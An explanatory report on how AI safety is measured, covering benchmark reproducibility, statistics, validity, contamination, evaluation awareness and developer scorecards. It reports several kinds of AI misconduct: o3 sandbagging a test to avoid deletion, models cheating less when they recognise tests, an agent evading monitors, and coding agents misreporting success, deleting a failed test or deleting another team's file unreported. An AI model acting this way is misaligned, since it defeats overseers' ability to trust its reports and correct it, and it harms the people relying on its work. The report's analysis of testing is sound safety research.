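The site uses three kinds of sources. Test results come from Every Eval Ever, a public collection with a common format. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) explains that a common format is needed because evaluators store their results in incompatible formats and different testing programs produce different scores. Information about the benchmarks comes from a system that uses a language model to summarise their papers and code repositories. Public catalogues supply facts about the models, such as their release dates.

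The software first splits each record into individual results. For instance, one record from Stanford's HELM project contains GPT-4o's scores on five benchmarks and their average. The software stores the five scores separately and marks the average as a summary, so it doesn't count as a sixth test. Next, it matches model names, since "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4" can all refer to the same model. Finally, it joins the results to the information about benchmarks and calculates four signals.

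| Signal | What the site checks |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Whether the record includes the temperature and the limit on answer length; for agents, also the testing program, the plan and the limits on the run |
| Completeness | How many of 28 items of information about the benchmark and its results are present |
| Provenance | Whether the developer or somebody else reported the score, and which risks the benchmark relates to |
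| Comparability | Whether scores for the same model and test differ by more than 5% of the scale, either between set-ups or between organisations |

Readers can choose between a technical view, which lists each missing setting, and a plain-language summary, where a missing setting appears as a statement that nobody documented how the model was prompted.

A result passes the reproducibility check if its record includes the two basic settings, even if the record omits the hardware or the random seed (a number that lets someone repeat the same random choices). An outsider may therefore be unable to get the same score even when a result passes.

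### What the audit found

In June 2026 the collection held about 102,000 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Ghosh and colleagues' main percentages have very different denominators.

| Finding | Share | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| At least one basic setting is missing | 96.5% | 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric |
| Only one organisation reported a result | 98.2% | 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark |
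| Organisations disagree by more than 5% of the scale | 7.2% | The roughly 900 pairs with several reporters |
| Organisations disagree by more than 5% of the scale | 51.9% | 181 groups of scores from several organisations on the same metric |

The first figure is lower than the number of results because several results can concern the same combination. The answer-length limit was missing for 95.6% of combinations and the temperature for 93.9%. For tests of agents, the plan and the limits on the run were always missing.

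A setting recorded as missing may still have been published in a PDF or in the developer's testing code, where the software did not find it. Ghosh and colleagues compared 180 pairs of model and benchmark for which both the developer and an outsider had reported results. On average, the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers' contained 0.0%. The exact zero probably reflects how the data was collected as much as what developers disclose. It is therefore hard to defend the line in the EvalEval Coalition's *All guides* that treats every undisclosed detail as "a claim deliberately not made".

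The completeness score has a similar problem. The median benchmark had only three of the 28 items (10.7%), but this mostly reflects how few benchmarks the automatic system had summarised, and is weak evidence of how well their makers had documented them. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching summary. Among the benchmarks GPT-5 was tested on, those with a summary averaged 93% of the items and those without averaged 11%.

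If only one organisation has published a score, readers have no other score to check it against. That organisation is often not the developer. Of the 213 results for GPT-5, 186 came from outsiders. Results reported only by the developer were more common for agent benchmarks (15.1%) than for safety benchmarks (0.8%).

Scores published by different organisations can differ widely. GPT-5's results on MATH-500 ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%, and the lower score implies about 14 times as many errors as the higher one. Hugging Face reported a score of 20.9% for Llama 3.2 on the general knowledge test MMLU-Pro, while Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. But Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, so the two organisations may not have tested the same model.

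The 51.9% is 94 of 181 groups. These groups are a tiny part of the collection, and organisations probably choose to test popular models and benchmarks, so the figure does not mean that half of all published scores are unreliable. The 7.2% is much lower because it is a share of all pairs with several reporters, and in most of those the organisations probably published scores on different metrics, which cannot conflict.

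Some of the disagreements may not be real. In a check of 200 benchmark names, the software matched 77.4% correctly, compared with 98.3% for model names. Treating two different benchmarks as one can create a false conflict, and treating one benchmark as two can hide a real conflict. Chance alone could also push a difference past the 5% threshold, since two more correct answers are enough on a 33-question test.

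### Will anyone fill in the forms?

The audit of Hugging Face model cards found that developers leave much of the existing paperwork blank, yet researchers keep proposing new forms. Ghosh and colleagues compare their project with 15 earlier schemes and tools. Pattnayak and Bhatia propose another form in *ReproEvalCard*, for systems that chain steps, such as searching for documents and then answering from them. A group called Evals-Consensus has published guidance on documenting and reporting evaluations, according to AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026). A small safety team with a release date to meet is unlikely to fill in all of these.

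Ghosh and colleagues agree that manual forms duplicate work and have rarely caught on, so they rely on software. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes tools that convert results from popular leaderboards into the common format and check each submission. The whole site updates daily, and a full rebuild takes less than 20 minutes.

This is a good answer for facts that a computer already has. A testing program uses the temperature, the length limit and the number of attempts when it runs, so it could save them with the score with almost no extra work. Model cards on Hugging Face show that this can work, since automatic tools wrote most of the few sections on environmental impact. But the developer still has to publish the record, and California's SB 53 does not require developers to disclose these settings.

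Software helps less with information that a person has to think about. Evaluation Cards has one field for a link to a plan registered before the test and another for whether a benchmark or model is still maintained. In June 2026, both fields were empty for every benchmark. The site was new, so this is only weak evidence that developers will never use them, but it is what we would expect if the objection were right.

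To answer STREAM's hardest questions, a developer must first decide why a test is relevant to a real attack and what score would change its decision. No software can extract a threshold that the developer never set. Writing the answers should not be a great burden, since McCaslin and colleagues provide a three-page template and estimate that many answers need only a few sentences.

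## Does a good score show that a model is safe?

If a developer answers all of STREAM's questions honestly, readers know exactly what it tested and how the model scored. They still have to work out what the score means for the people who will use the model.

### How much of a score is luck?

Imagine that one model gives a safe answer to 90% of 500 test questions and its successor to 92%. The successor did better by only ten questions, and another 500 questions of the same kind could easily have reversed the order. The usual formula for the 95% margin of error on the difference is:

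1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10 / 500 + 0.92 × 0.08 / 500) ≈ 0.035

The margin of error is 3.5 points, so the newer model's true score could be anywhere from 1.5 points below the older model's to 5.5 points above it. The developer would need about 1,600 questions for a two-point lead to just exceed the margin.

This formula treats the two scores as separate samples. If both models answered the same questions, readers can learn more by looking only at the questions where one model succeeded and the other failed. Suppose there were 14 of these and the successor succeeded on 12. Luck alone would produce such a lopsided split only about 1% of the time. If there were 90 and the successor succeeded on 50, it would still lead by ten questions, but that could easily be luck. Readers can't tell these cases apart unless the developer publishes the results for each question.

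A model with a perfect score can also fail in use. A model that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 independent trials without a failure (0.99³⁰⁰), so a perfect score on 300 trials cannot rule out a failure rate of up to about 1%. At that rate, a model that receives ten million similar requests a day would fail 100,000 times a day. To rule out a rate above one in a million, testers would need about three million trials without a failure, and a model that failed once in a million requests would still fail ten times a day.

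The test requests have to be independent. If a tester rewords one request 300 times, the results are weak evidence of how the model handles other requests. The requests also have to resemble those the model will receive, and an attacker looks for ones that testers missed.

*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) proposes reporting a confidence interval with every score. It also proposes that a few critical results override the rest, so that an agent receives the lowest safety grade if it takes unsafe actions at a rate of 20% or more. The confidence intervals are sensible, but the 20% threshold is very lenient, since an agent with a rate of 19% would not trigger it. Raza and colleagues have not yet tested the framework in practice.

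### Does the test measure safety?

Extra questions reduce the role of luck, but they don't help if the test measures the wrong thing. Psychologists face the same problem of construct validity. A questionnaire about extraversion is valid only if people who score high on it behave in a more outgoing way.

Safety is particularly hard to measure because it depends on what people do with a model. Knowledge of chemistry, for example, makes a model a better tutor but also more useful to a poisoner. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) compares GPT-5 with the much older GPT-2. GPT-5 has far more knowledge but may be less safe, because someone could use it to design a weapon, while GPT-2 is too weak to help with that.

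Many safety benchmarks reward general ability. *Safetywashing* (2024), by Ren and colleagues, compared dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general capabilities. Many of the safety scores correlated closely with capability and with the computation used in training. A developer could therefore train a bigger model, do no extra safety work, and present the higher score as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues called this "safetywashing" and recommended that safety researchers focus on goals they can separate from general capability.

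A benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate with capability. If a more capable model gives fewer wrong answers about drug doses, patients are safer. But such a score is poor evidence about the developer's safety work, and it may not reflect dangers that grow with capability.

In a broader check, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. They grouped the benchmarks by what their makers said they measured, such as bias or refusal, and compared how the benchmarks ranked the models. Two bias benchmarks should rank the models in roughly the same order, and should agree less with a reasoning benchmark than with each other.

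Safety benchmarks for the same concept often agreed only weakly. This could mean that some are invalid, or that they measure different parts of a broad concept. For example, a model may be good at refusing to write insults but not at refusing to explain a poison. Either way, a buyer can't assume that a model that does well on one refusal test will do well on another. In some cases, benchmarks with the same format, such as multiple choice, agreed more closely than benchmarks for the same concept.

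Desai and colleagues found that BBQ, a bias benchmark that asks questions about people from different social groups, produced an accuracy ranking of models that was closer to the rankings from reasoning benchmarks than to those from other bias benchmarks. A bank that used this score to choose the least biased model might instead be choosing the best reasoner. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a commercial model, so buyers may have no better figure to use.

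Researchers had raised such problems before. Desai and colleagues cite several earlier works, including BetterBench (Reuel et al., 2024), which assessed the quality of benchmarks.

The newer evidence also suggests that safetywashing is only part of the problem. Desai and colleagues found that many safety benchmarks rank models in quite different orders, which would not happen if they all measured general capability. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined benchmarks for agents, using about 20 models, and found that general capability had a correlation of 0.60 with success at ordinary tasks but only 0.08 with the results of jailbreak tests, where zero means no relationship. These figures are rough because the sample is small. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents, also concludes that capability and safety improve only partly together. It reports that training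 aimed at safety made agents much less vulnerable than greater capability alone would predict. Readers therefore need to check each benchmark, ideally by asking whether a model's safety score rose more than its general capability would predict.

### Answering a question and acting on it

Desai and colleagues used only benchmarks in which a model gives a single reply. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that such replies are poor evidence of what an agent will do. In one of their examples, from the TrustLLM benchmark, the model plays a babysitter and chooses between exposing the child to something potentially lethal and keeping the child safe and entertained. Picking the second answer shows that the model knows which answer is right.

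An agent consists of a model and a "scaffold", the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions for planning. To infer an agent's safety from a questionnaire, a tester has to assume that the model's answers carry over to its behaviour inside a scaffold, and that behaviour in a few situations carries over to all the others that matter. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young focus on the first assumption and see four differences that could make it false.

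The agent's inputs are much messier than a questionnaire's. In their example, a questionnaire tells a model that its developer will retire it tomorrow and asks whether it would secretly copy itself. A real agent would have to pick this news out of an email about an upgrade, among messages about lunch and a fire safety policy, and nobody would point out that it faced a moral choice.

The agent's outputs differ too, because it builds its own plan instead of choosing from a list, and each step of a harmful plan can look harmless. It also interacts with its surroundings over many steps and can change course as it learns what works. The scaffold also changes how the model processes information, for instance by prompting it to plan or storing notes from earlier work.

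As direct evidence, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite research in which models refused harmful requests in a chat, but agents built on the same models often carried them out, without any jailbreak. In another study, standard safety training made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agent tasks. Models also often change their answers when a tester rewords a question without changing its meaning. If a model predicts two different actions for the same situation, at least one prediction must be wrong.

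Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept that this evidence is preliminary, and much of it comes from older models. Their argument is strong against questionnaires but weaker against tests in which an agent acts, such as OpenAI's simulated coding tasks for GPT-6 Astra. Those tests largely avoid the first assumption, though not the second.

### When the answers have leaked

Contamination makes a score misleading in a different way. Suppose a model can solve 60% of the problems in a field, but 100 of the 500 test questions were in its training data and it remembers the answers. It gets those 100 right and 60% of the other 400, for a score of 68%. The eight extra points are more than twice the margin of error in the earlier example, and asking more questions from the same leaked source would not remove them.

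A model with web access can also find the answers during the test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that this happened on BrowseComp, which tests how well a model finds obscure information online. Answers had leaked through academic papers, blog posts and GitHub, where programmers share code, so Claude Opus 4.6 could come across them in its search results. In some cases, it worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. Anthropic could not have prevented this just by cleaning the training data.

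The effect of leaked answers on a safety score depends on what the test measures. If the questions are about biological weapons, leaked answers make the model look more dangerous than it is, which errs on the side of caution. If the test measures refusals, the model may have learned to refuse the exact requests in the test but not new ones, so it looks safer than it is. It therefore mattered that OpenAI kept some of its jailbreak prompts for Astra out of the training data.

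Raza and colleagues would discard a benchmark result once their contamination measure reaches 0.40. If that measure is the share of leaked questions, they would keep the result in the example above.

### Why it is harder to show that an ability is absent

When a model fails a test of a dangerous ability, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have drawn it out. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite an experiment with OpenAI's o1-preview on a set of machine learning competitions. With one scaffold, 13.6% of its solutions beat the median human competitor, compared with 59.1% with a better scaffold. Anyone who had seen only the first result would have badly underestimated the model.

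For this reason, researchers often treat such results only as a lower bound on what a model can do. An attacker may have more time or a better scaffold than the testers did, and people keep finding new ways to use a model after its release.

A model can also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a chemistry test that OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research gave to o3 in 2025. A hidden note said that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers but deliberately failed the test, although it had no instruction to preserve itself. This is harder to dismiss because OpenAI found that Astra could underperform without being caught when testers told it to evade the monitors.

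A success is much better evidence than a failure. If an agent breaks into a well-protected system once, under conditions the testers control, it is able to do so. The testers still need to rule out the possibility that the answer leaked or that the model found a shortcut that earned credit without doing the task. In its guidance on third-party evaluations, OpenAI asks evaluators to explain how they checked for such shortcuts and for refusals that could hide an ability.

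This asymmetry affects how much confidence readers should have in different claims in system cards. OpenAI claims that an ability is present when it finds that Astra has reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, whereas Anthropic claims that one is absent when it concludes that Mythos 5.2 has not reached its second biological threshold. Anthropic's exercise with human participants was a more serious test of this ability than a list of questions, but a more skilled user might still have produced a workable plan. A developer should therefore have to provide stronger evidence when it justifies a release by what its model cannot do.

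### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness was rare in early 2025. According to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, the speaker's team first saw it occur spontaneously in Claude Sonnet 3.7, which remarked in perhaps 1% or 2% of cases that it might be in a test. By early 2026, O'Brien reports, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time in testing by the UK's AI Security Institute, up from 72% for its predecessor. But it mentioned this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%, so testers who only read what a model writes would miss most cases.

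Ivanov notes in a forum post on the model's system card that Apollo Research gave evaluation awareness as a reason why it could not properly assess the model's alignment. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reported in June that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within months. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that the Singapore lab Neo Research scored one of them, Kimi K2.6, at 60%.

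A model's ability to recognise a test makes its score misleading only if it behaves differently when tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a researcher writing as peralice (November 2026) tried to measure this difference by giving models a tempting chance to cheat at a task. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same statement barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. These results are tentative because they cover one task and took only a couple of days to collect.

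Such a difference could badly mislead a tester. If a model had Fable 5.2's two cheating rates and recognised eight tests in ten, the tester would see it cheat about 12% of the time (0.8 × 7% + 0.2 × 34%), while people using it for ordinary work would see it cheat 34% of the time.

Across a wider set of these traps, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5. Despite this apparent large improvement in honesty, Fable 5.2 exploited an accidental flaw in the scoring of an ordinary programming task that peralice gave it.

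Anthropic also uses tools that read the model's internal state to look for signs that it is aware of being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), another forum post, reports that awareness of the test appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of automated audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The post mainly criticises Anthropic for not estimating how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, readers know to trust the audit less, but not how much less, or whether the model is better or worse than it looked.

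A model that is aware of being tested can look less safe than it is in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), which OpenAI published in November, studied six models on long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or some other obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six made the right decision less often in tests than in comparable real use.

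Hsu and Arnesen think the models guessed what the test was about, often wrongly. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective. In an experiment, telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the correct objective or a wrong one moved its success rate substantially, in opposite directions. This may also explain the result for Fable 5.2, because the added line stated both that the test was a benchmark and what it measured. OpenAI has an interest in finding that agents behave better in real use, so it would help if outsiders repeated the study.

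OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) includes a section on evaluation awareness and how far test results apply outside the test. *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), AIAIAI.FYI's summary of The Decoder's report, explains that a model that notices a test may give the answers evaluators expect. Inconsistent data or unrealistic tool responses can reveal that a task is a test. Developers can remove these clues, but a more capable model may notice subtler ones.

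### From the test to real use

Even a model that never recognised that it was being tested could behave differently after release, because users bring problems that the testers didn't think of. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) points out that testers' prompts can be narrow or unrepresentative, and suggests using real conversations as well.

Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, similarly studied 8,600 real sessions in which agents wrote code, for the nonprofit evaluator Transluce. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of sessions and evaded monitoring in about 2%. For example, one agent deleted a test it had failed to update, then announced that it had converted the tests.

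With 8,600 sessions, the margin of error on a 2% rate is only about 0.3 percentage points. But the sessions came from a public dataset and from Transluce's own work, so the rate may be quite different in a bank or a hospital, and collecting more sessions from the same sources wouldn't correct for that.

### How far can more testing help?

Tests are still useful, and several tests with different weaknesses can rule out much more than one test can. If 200 of 1,000 models have a dangerous ability, a test that catches 80% of them and never raises a false alarm will catch 160 and miss 40. Dangerous models then make up about 5% of those that pass, down from 20% of the original group. A second test, just as good but with unrelated weaknesses, would catch 32 of the remaining 40 and reduce the share to about 1%.

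The second test helps only if it fails for different reasons than the first. If the 40 models passed the first test because they recognised it as a test, and they also recognise the second, the share stays at 5% however many similar tests the developer adds. Variety therefore matters more than the number of tests. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), an update to a tool for automated audits, added 70 scenarios and several changes to make the tests more realistic. A developer can also combine tests that rely on different evidence, such as questions, tasks for agents, attacks by outside experts and readings of the model's internal state.

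Independent testers can notice mistakes that the developer's staff share. *Beyond the Leaderboard* reports that several of the most cited agent benchmarks needed substantial corrections after outsiders checked them. In November 2026, Transluce agreed to place staff at OpenAI for six weeks to examine how well the company's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and exploitation of flawed scoring, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

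The weakness that tests are most likely to share is that a model may behave differently when a request looks like a test. Monitoring real use helps with this because real requests look less like tests, but the evidence arrives only after people have started to use the model. A developer can limit the damage by releasing the model in stages, starting with a small group of users and watching closely. If 1,000 people each make ten requests a day, the developer has 300,000 requests to examine after a month. If none of them led to a failure, the true failure rate for similar requests is probably below one in 100,000, provided that the monitoring would have caught a failure.

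## How are models and developers graded, and why do the grades differ?

Buyers and legislators are more likely to see a grade than to work through failure rates and margins of error, and that grade depends heavily on what the graders decided to measure. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) gives the Chinese company Alibaba a D- for safety overall, but lists one of its models as the best performer on a well-known set of safety tests.

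These results are compatible because they measure different things. The test score measures the model's behaviour, mainly what it does when someone asks for help with something harmful. The D- mostly reflects the company's practices, such as whether it has published a safety framework and whether outsiders test its models before release. Careful procedures don't guarantee that a model will be hard to trick, and a company with hardly any procedures can release one that refuses reliably. The Foundation Model Transparency Index also grades company practices, but only those concerning disclosure.

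### Nine companies on one report card

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. Its Summer 2026 index assesses nine companies using 37 indicators in six domains. Staff gathered evidence up to 3 June from company documents, news reports, published test results and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best. They followed a written scale, on which an F for risk assessment, for example, means no credible assessment. But each expert decided how much each indicator should count.

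The institute converted the letters to American grade points (4.0 for an A, 3.0 for a B, and so on, with intermediate values for plus and minus grades). It averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores with equal weight.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
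| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
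| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

"Existential safety" covers a company's plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. "Current harms" combines test results with privacy, military use and the company's record of serious incidents. xAI failed the "Current harms" domain partly because of reports that people had used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexual images of minors.

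The numeric scores are more informative than the letter grades. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both received a C, although OpenAI scored 0.27 points higher and missed a C+ by 0.02 points. The institute's report lists OpenAI's grade as a C+ in one passage and a C in the table.

The grades also go out of date quickly. The experts graded OpenAI on GPT-5.5, which the company has since replaced several times, and on evidence from before its agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

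### Twelve safety frameworks against 65 criteria

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) focuses more narrowly on what companies have promised to do. Stelling, Murray and colleagues, working at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the frameworks that 12 companies published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance.

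By these standards, a company should first state how much risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. It should then choose a measurable warning sign and decide in advance how strong its protections must be when that sign appears. For example, it might commit to blocking 99% of attempted misuse before it releases any model that scores above 60% on a hacking test. If it cannot meet its own standard, it should pause.

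Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and most scored close to zero on looking for unidentified dangers. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audits. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, which makes it hard to show that a company broke a commitment.

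Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling" from the best score any company achieved on each criterion. Suppose one company scores 80% and 20% on two equally weighted criteria and another scores 30% and 60%. Their averages are 50% and 45%, but the ceiling is 70%, the average of 80% and 60%. For the real frameworks, the ceiling is 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest for governance, where the ceiling is 75% and the median is 20%. These gaps are good evidence that companies could improve without waiting for new science, since appointing a risk officer or an internal auditor is routine elsewhere, but weaker evidence that one company could adopt every best practice at once.

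Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic's framework 34%, which looks much worse than the B- it received from the Future of Life Institute, even though the institute borrowed SaferAI's criteria and some of its evidence. The grades differ partly because Stelling and colleagues measured companies against mature industries, while the institute's experts used a more general scale of their own. Anthropic had also revised its framework between the two assessments. Both scorecards rank Anthropic's framework best, but because they share criteria, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated graders would be.

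Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and that a company may not do what its framework promises. But they published a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so anyone can dispute them. The institute keeps its experts' individual grades confidential.

### What counts as a safe model?

Alibaba's high scores come from Stanford's *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), which combines five benchmarks covering violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception. By March 2024, developers of leading models had used only 12 of the 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, so the Stanford team wanted a standard set. A model scores well mainly by refusing harmful requests, though one of the five benchmarks also checks that it remains helpful with harmless ones.

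In the institute's table of these results, Alibaba's Qwen model averages 0.98 out of 1, just ahead of OpenAI's 0.97 and Anthropic's 0.96. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro averages 0.87 across four benchmarks, excluding its score of zero on the fifth, the bias benchmark BBQ. Random guessing would score above zero, so the scoring program probably failed to recognise Gemini's answers. With the zero included, Gemini's average would be 0.70, close to Mistral's 0.67 at the bottom of the table. Leaving out a faulty result is reasonable, but a reader who sees only the average would not know that a result is missing.

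A newer scorecard also penalizes unnecessary refusals. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced the company's Safety Index on 1 December. Each model receives harmful requests and harmless ones on the same subjects, and its score combines the share of harmful requests it refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers. Without the harmless requests, a model that refused everything would rank first. Refusing harmful requests counts for more than answering harmless ones because the harms are so serious.

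The Safety Index combines four public evaluations with a private company's own test of whether models keep refusing when users try common tricks. It is deliberately limited to harms that almost everyone condemns, and leaves out bias, manipulation and privacy, where the right answer depends more on judgement or context. This makes the scores easier to defend, but they would not help a school worried that a chatbot might manipulate its pupils.

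The first full version of AILuminate, released by the industry consortium MLCommons in December 2024, covers 12 categories of hazard and gives chatbots one of five grades, from "Poor" to "Excellent". Most of the grades depend on how often a chatbot gives unsafe answers compared with a set of reference models. A "Good" chatbot is therefore roughly as safe as the reference models, but a buyer cannot tell from the grade whether those models are safe enough. Only "Excellent" has a fixed limit, of fewer than one unsafe answer in 1,000.

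*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), from the research group FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to make a model reliably help with a chemical, biological or cyber attack. FAR.AI's testers broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each, but did not break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. A legislator can immediately understand a result expressed in dollars, but these results do not show that Fable 5 and Sol are unbreakable.

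The Future of Life Institute had graded Google on the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and had given the company a C+ for risk assessment, the same grade as Anthropic and OpenAI. That grade measures how thoroughly a developer tests its model, not whether the safeguards work.

All of these tests concern answers to harmful requests. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on 1 December, also tests what agents do when nobody asks for anything harmful. One of its 17 benchmarks uses 25 scenarios to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up storage space. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

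Cheating rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, and OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least. But two newer Google models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6% of runs. A single grade for Google would hide these differences, which matter to a customer choosing between its products. The low rates may also understate cheating, since agents may behave better when they recognise a test, as Claude Fable 5.2 did in peralice's experiment.

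Gray Swan also reports that attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeed 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon. Over ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be about 13% against Astra and 44% against Neon.

| Scorecard | What it grades | What earns a good result |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Mostly company practices | Experts judge the company's safety work to be strong |
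| Stelling and colleagues | Written safety frameworks | Specific commitments like those in other dangerous industries |
| Kaiyom and colleagues | Model answers | Refusing harmful requests and avoiding bias |
| Artificial Analysis | Model answers | Refusing harmful requests and answering similar harmless ones |
| AILuminate | Chatbot answers | Fewer unsafe answers than the reference models |
| *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* | Safeguards | A high cost to defeat them |
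| Gray Swan | Safeguards and agents | Few successful attacks and little cheating |

### How weights can change the winner

Even graders who agree on every score can disagree about who won. Suppose developer A scores 90 for governance and 50 for testing, while developer B scores 60 and 75. With equal weights, A leads by 70 to 67.5. If testing counts for 60% of the total, B leads:

A: 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 50 = 66

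B: 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 75 = 69

The two developers tie when testing counts for about 55%, so a small, reasonable change in the weights reverses the ranking. The choice to average also matters, because it lets A's good governance make up for its weak testing. If the grade were each developer's lowest score, B would win 60 to 50. That rule makes more sense when a single serious weakness can cause a disaster.

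The top of the Future of Life Institute's ranking is much more robust than this example. Anthropic's letter grade equals or beats OpenAI's in every domain, and OpenAI's equals or beats Google DeepMind's, so almost any set of weights would leave the three in the same order. The weights matter more lower in the ranking. Alibaba did better than Meta on current harms but the same or worse in every other domain. Judging by the letter grades, it would overtake Meta if current harms counted for about 40% of the total instead of a sixth.

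Equal weights for domains can also produce very unequal weights for indicators. Three of the institute's four governance indicators concern whistleblowing. If the experts had counted all the indicators in a domain equally, whistleblowing would have made up an eighth of the overall grade, and a company's record of serious incidents, one of nine indicators of current harms, less than 2%. Few people would choose those proportions. The experts were free to weight indicators differently, and xAI's F suggests that some did, but readers cannot see what weights they used.

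No single set of weights is correct for everyone, since a hospital and a newspaper may reasonably want different things from a model. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that improving a model in one respect can make it worse in another, such as when better privacy reduces fairness, and that no framework exists for making these trade-offs. Graders can help by publishing the separate scores, as the institute does for its domains, so that readers can apply their own weights.

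### Who does the grading?

Expert judgement lets graders consider things that a checklist would miss, but it makes close results unreliable. If three experts grade a domain and one of them changes a D to a B, the company's overall score rises by 0.11 points, which is more than the 0.01 points separating Z.ai and Alibaba. The experts also disagreed about how to treat a lack of information. Some found little to assess in the whistleblowing record of companies such as Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation at those companies.

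*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) suggests Delphi studies as one way to grade frameworks. In a Delphi study, experts usually grade separately, see one another's reasons and then grade again. This can reduce misunderstandings, but not biases the whole panel shares.

The panel's shared views are a fair concern. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long advocated aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk, and that several of the experts are prominent in the same cause. One indicator measures agreement with a policy rather than how safely a company works, since it records whether the company has endorsed an open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

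These views probably affect how harsh the grades are more than how the companies rank. Without the existential safety domain, where the panel's concerns matter most, the top four companies would stay in the same order and gain at most roughly a quarter of a grade point. Someone who thinks the panel exaggerates the danger can therefore ignore the low top grade of C+ and still learn something from the gap between Anthropic's grade and xAI's.

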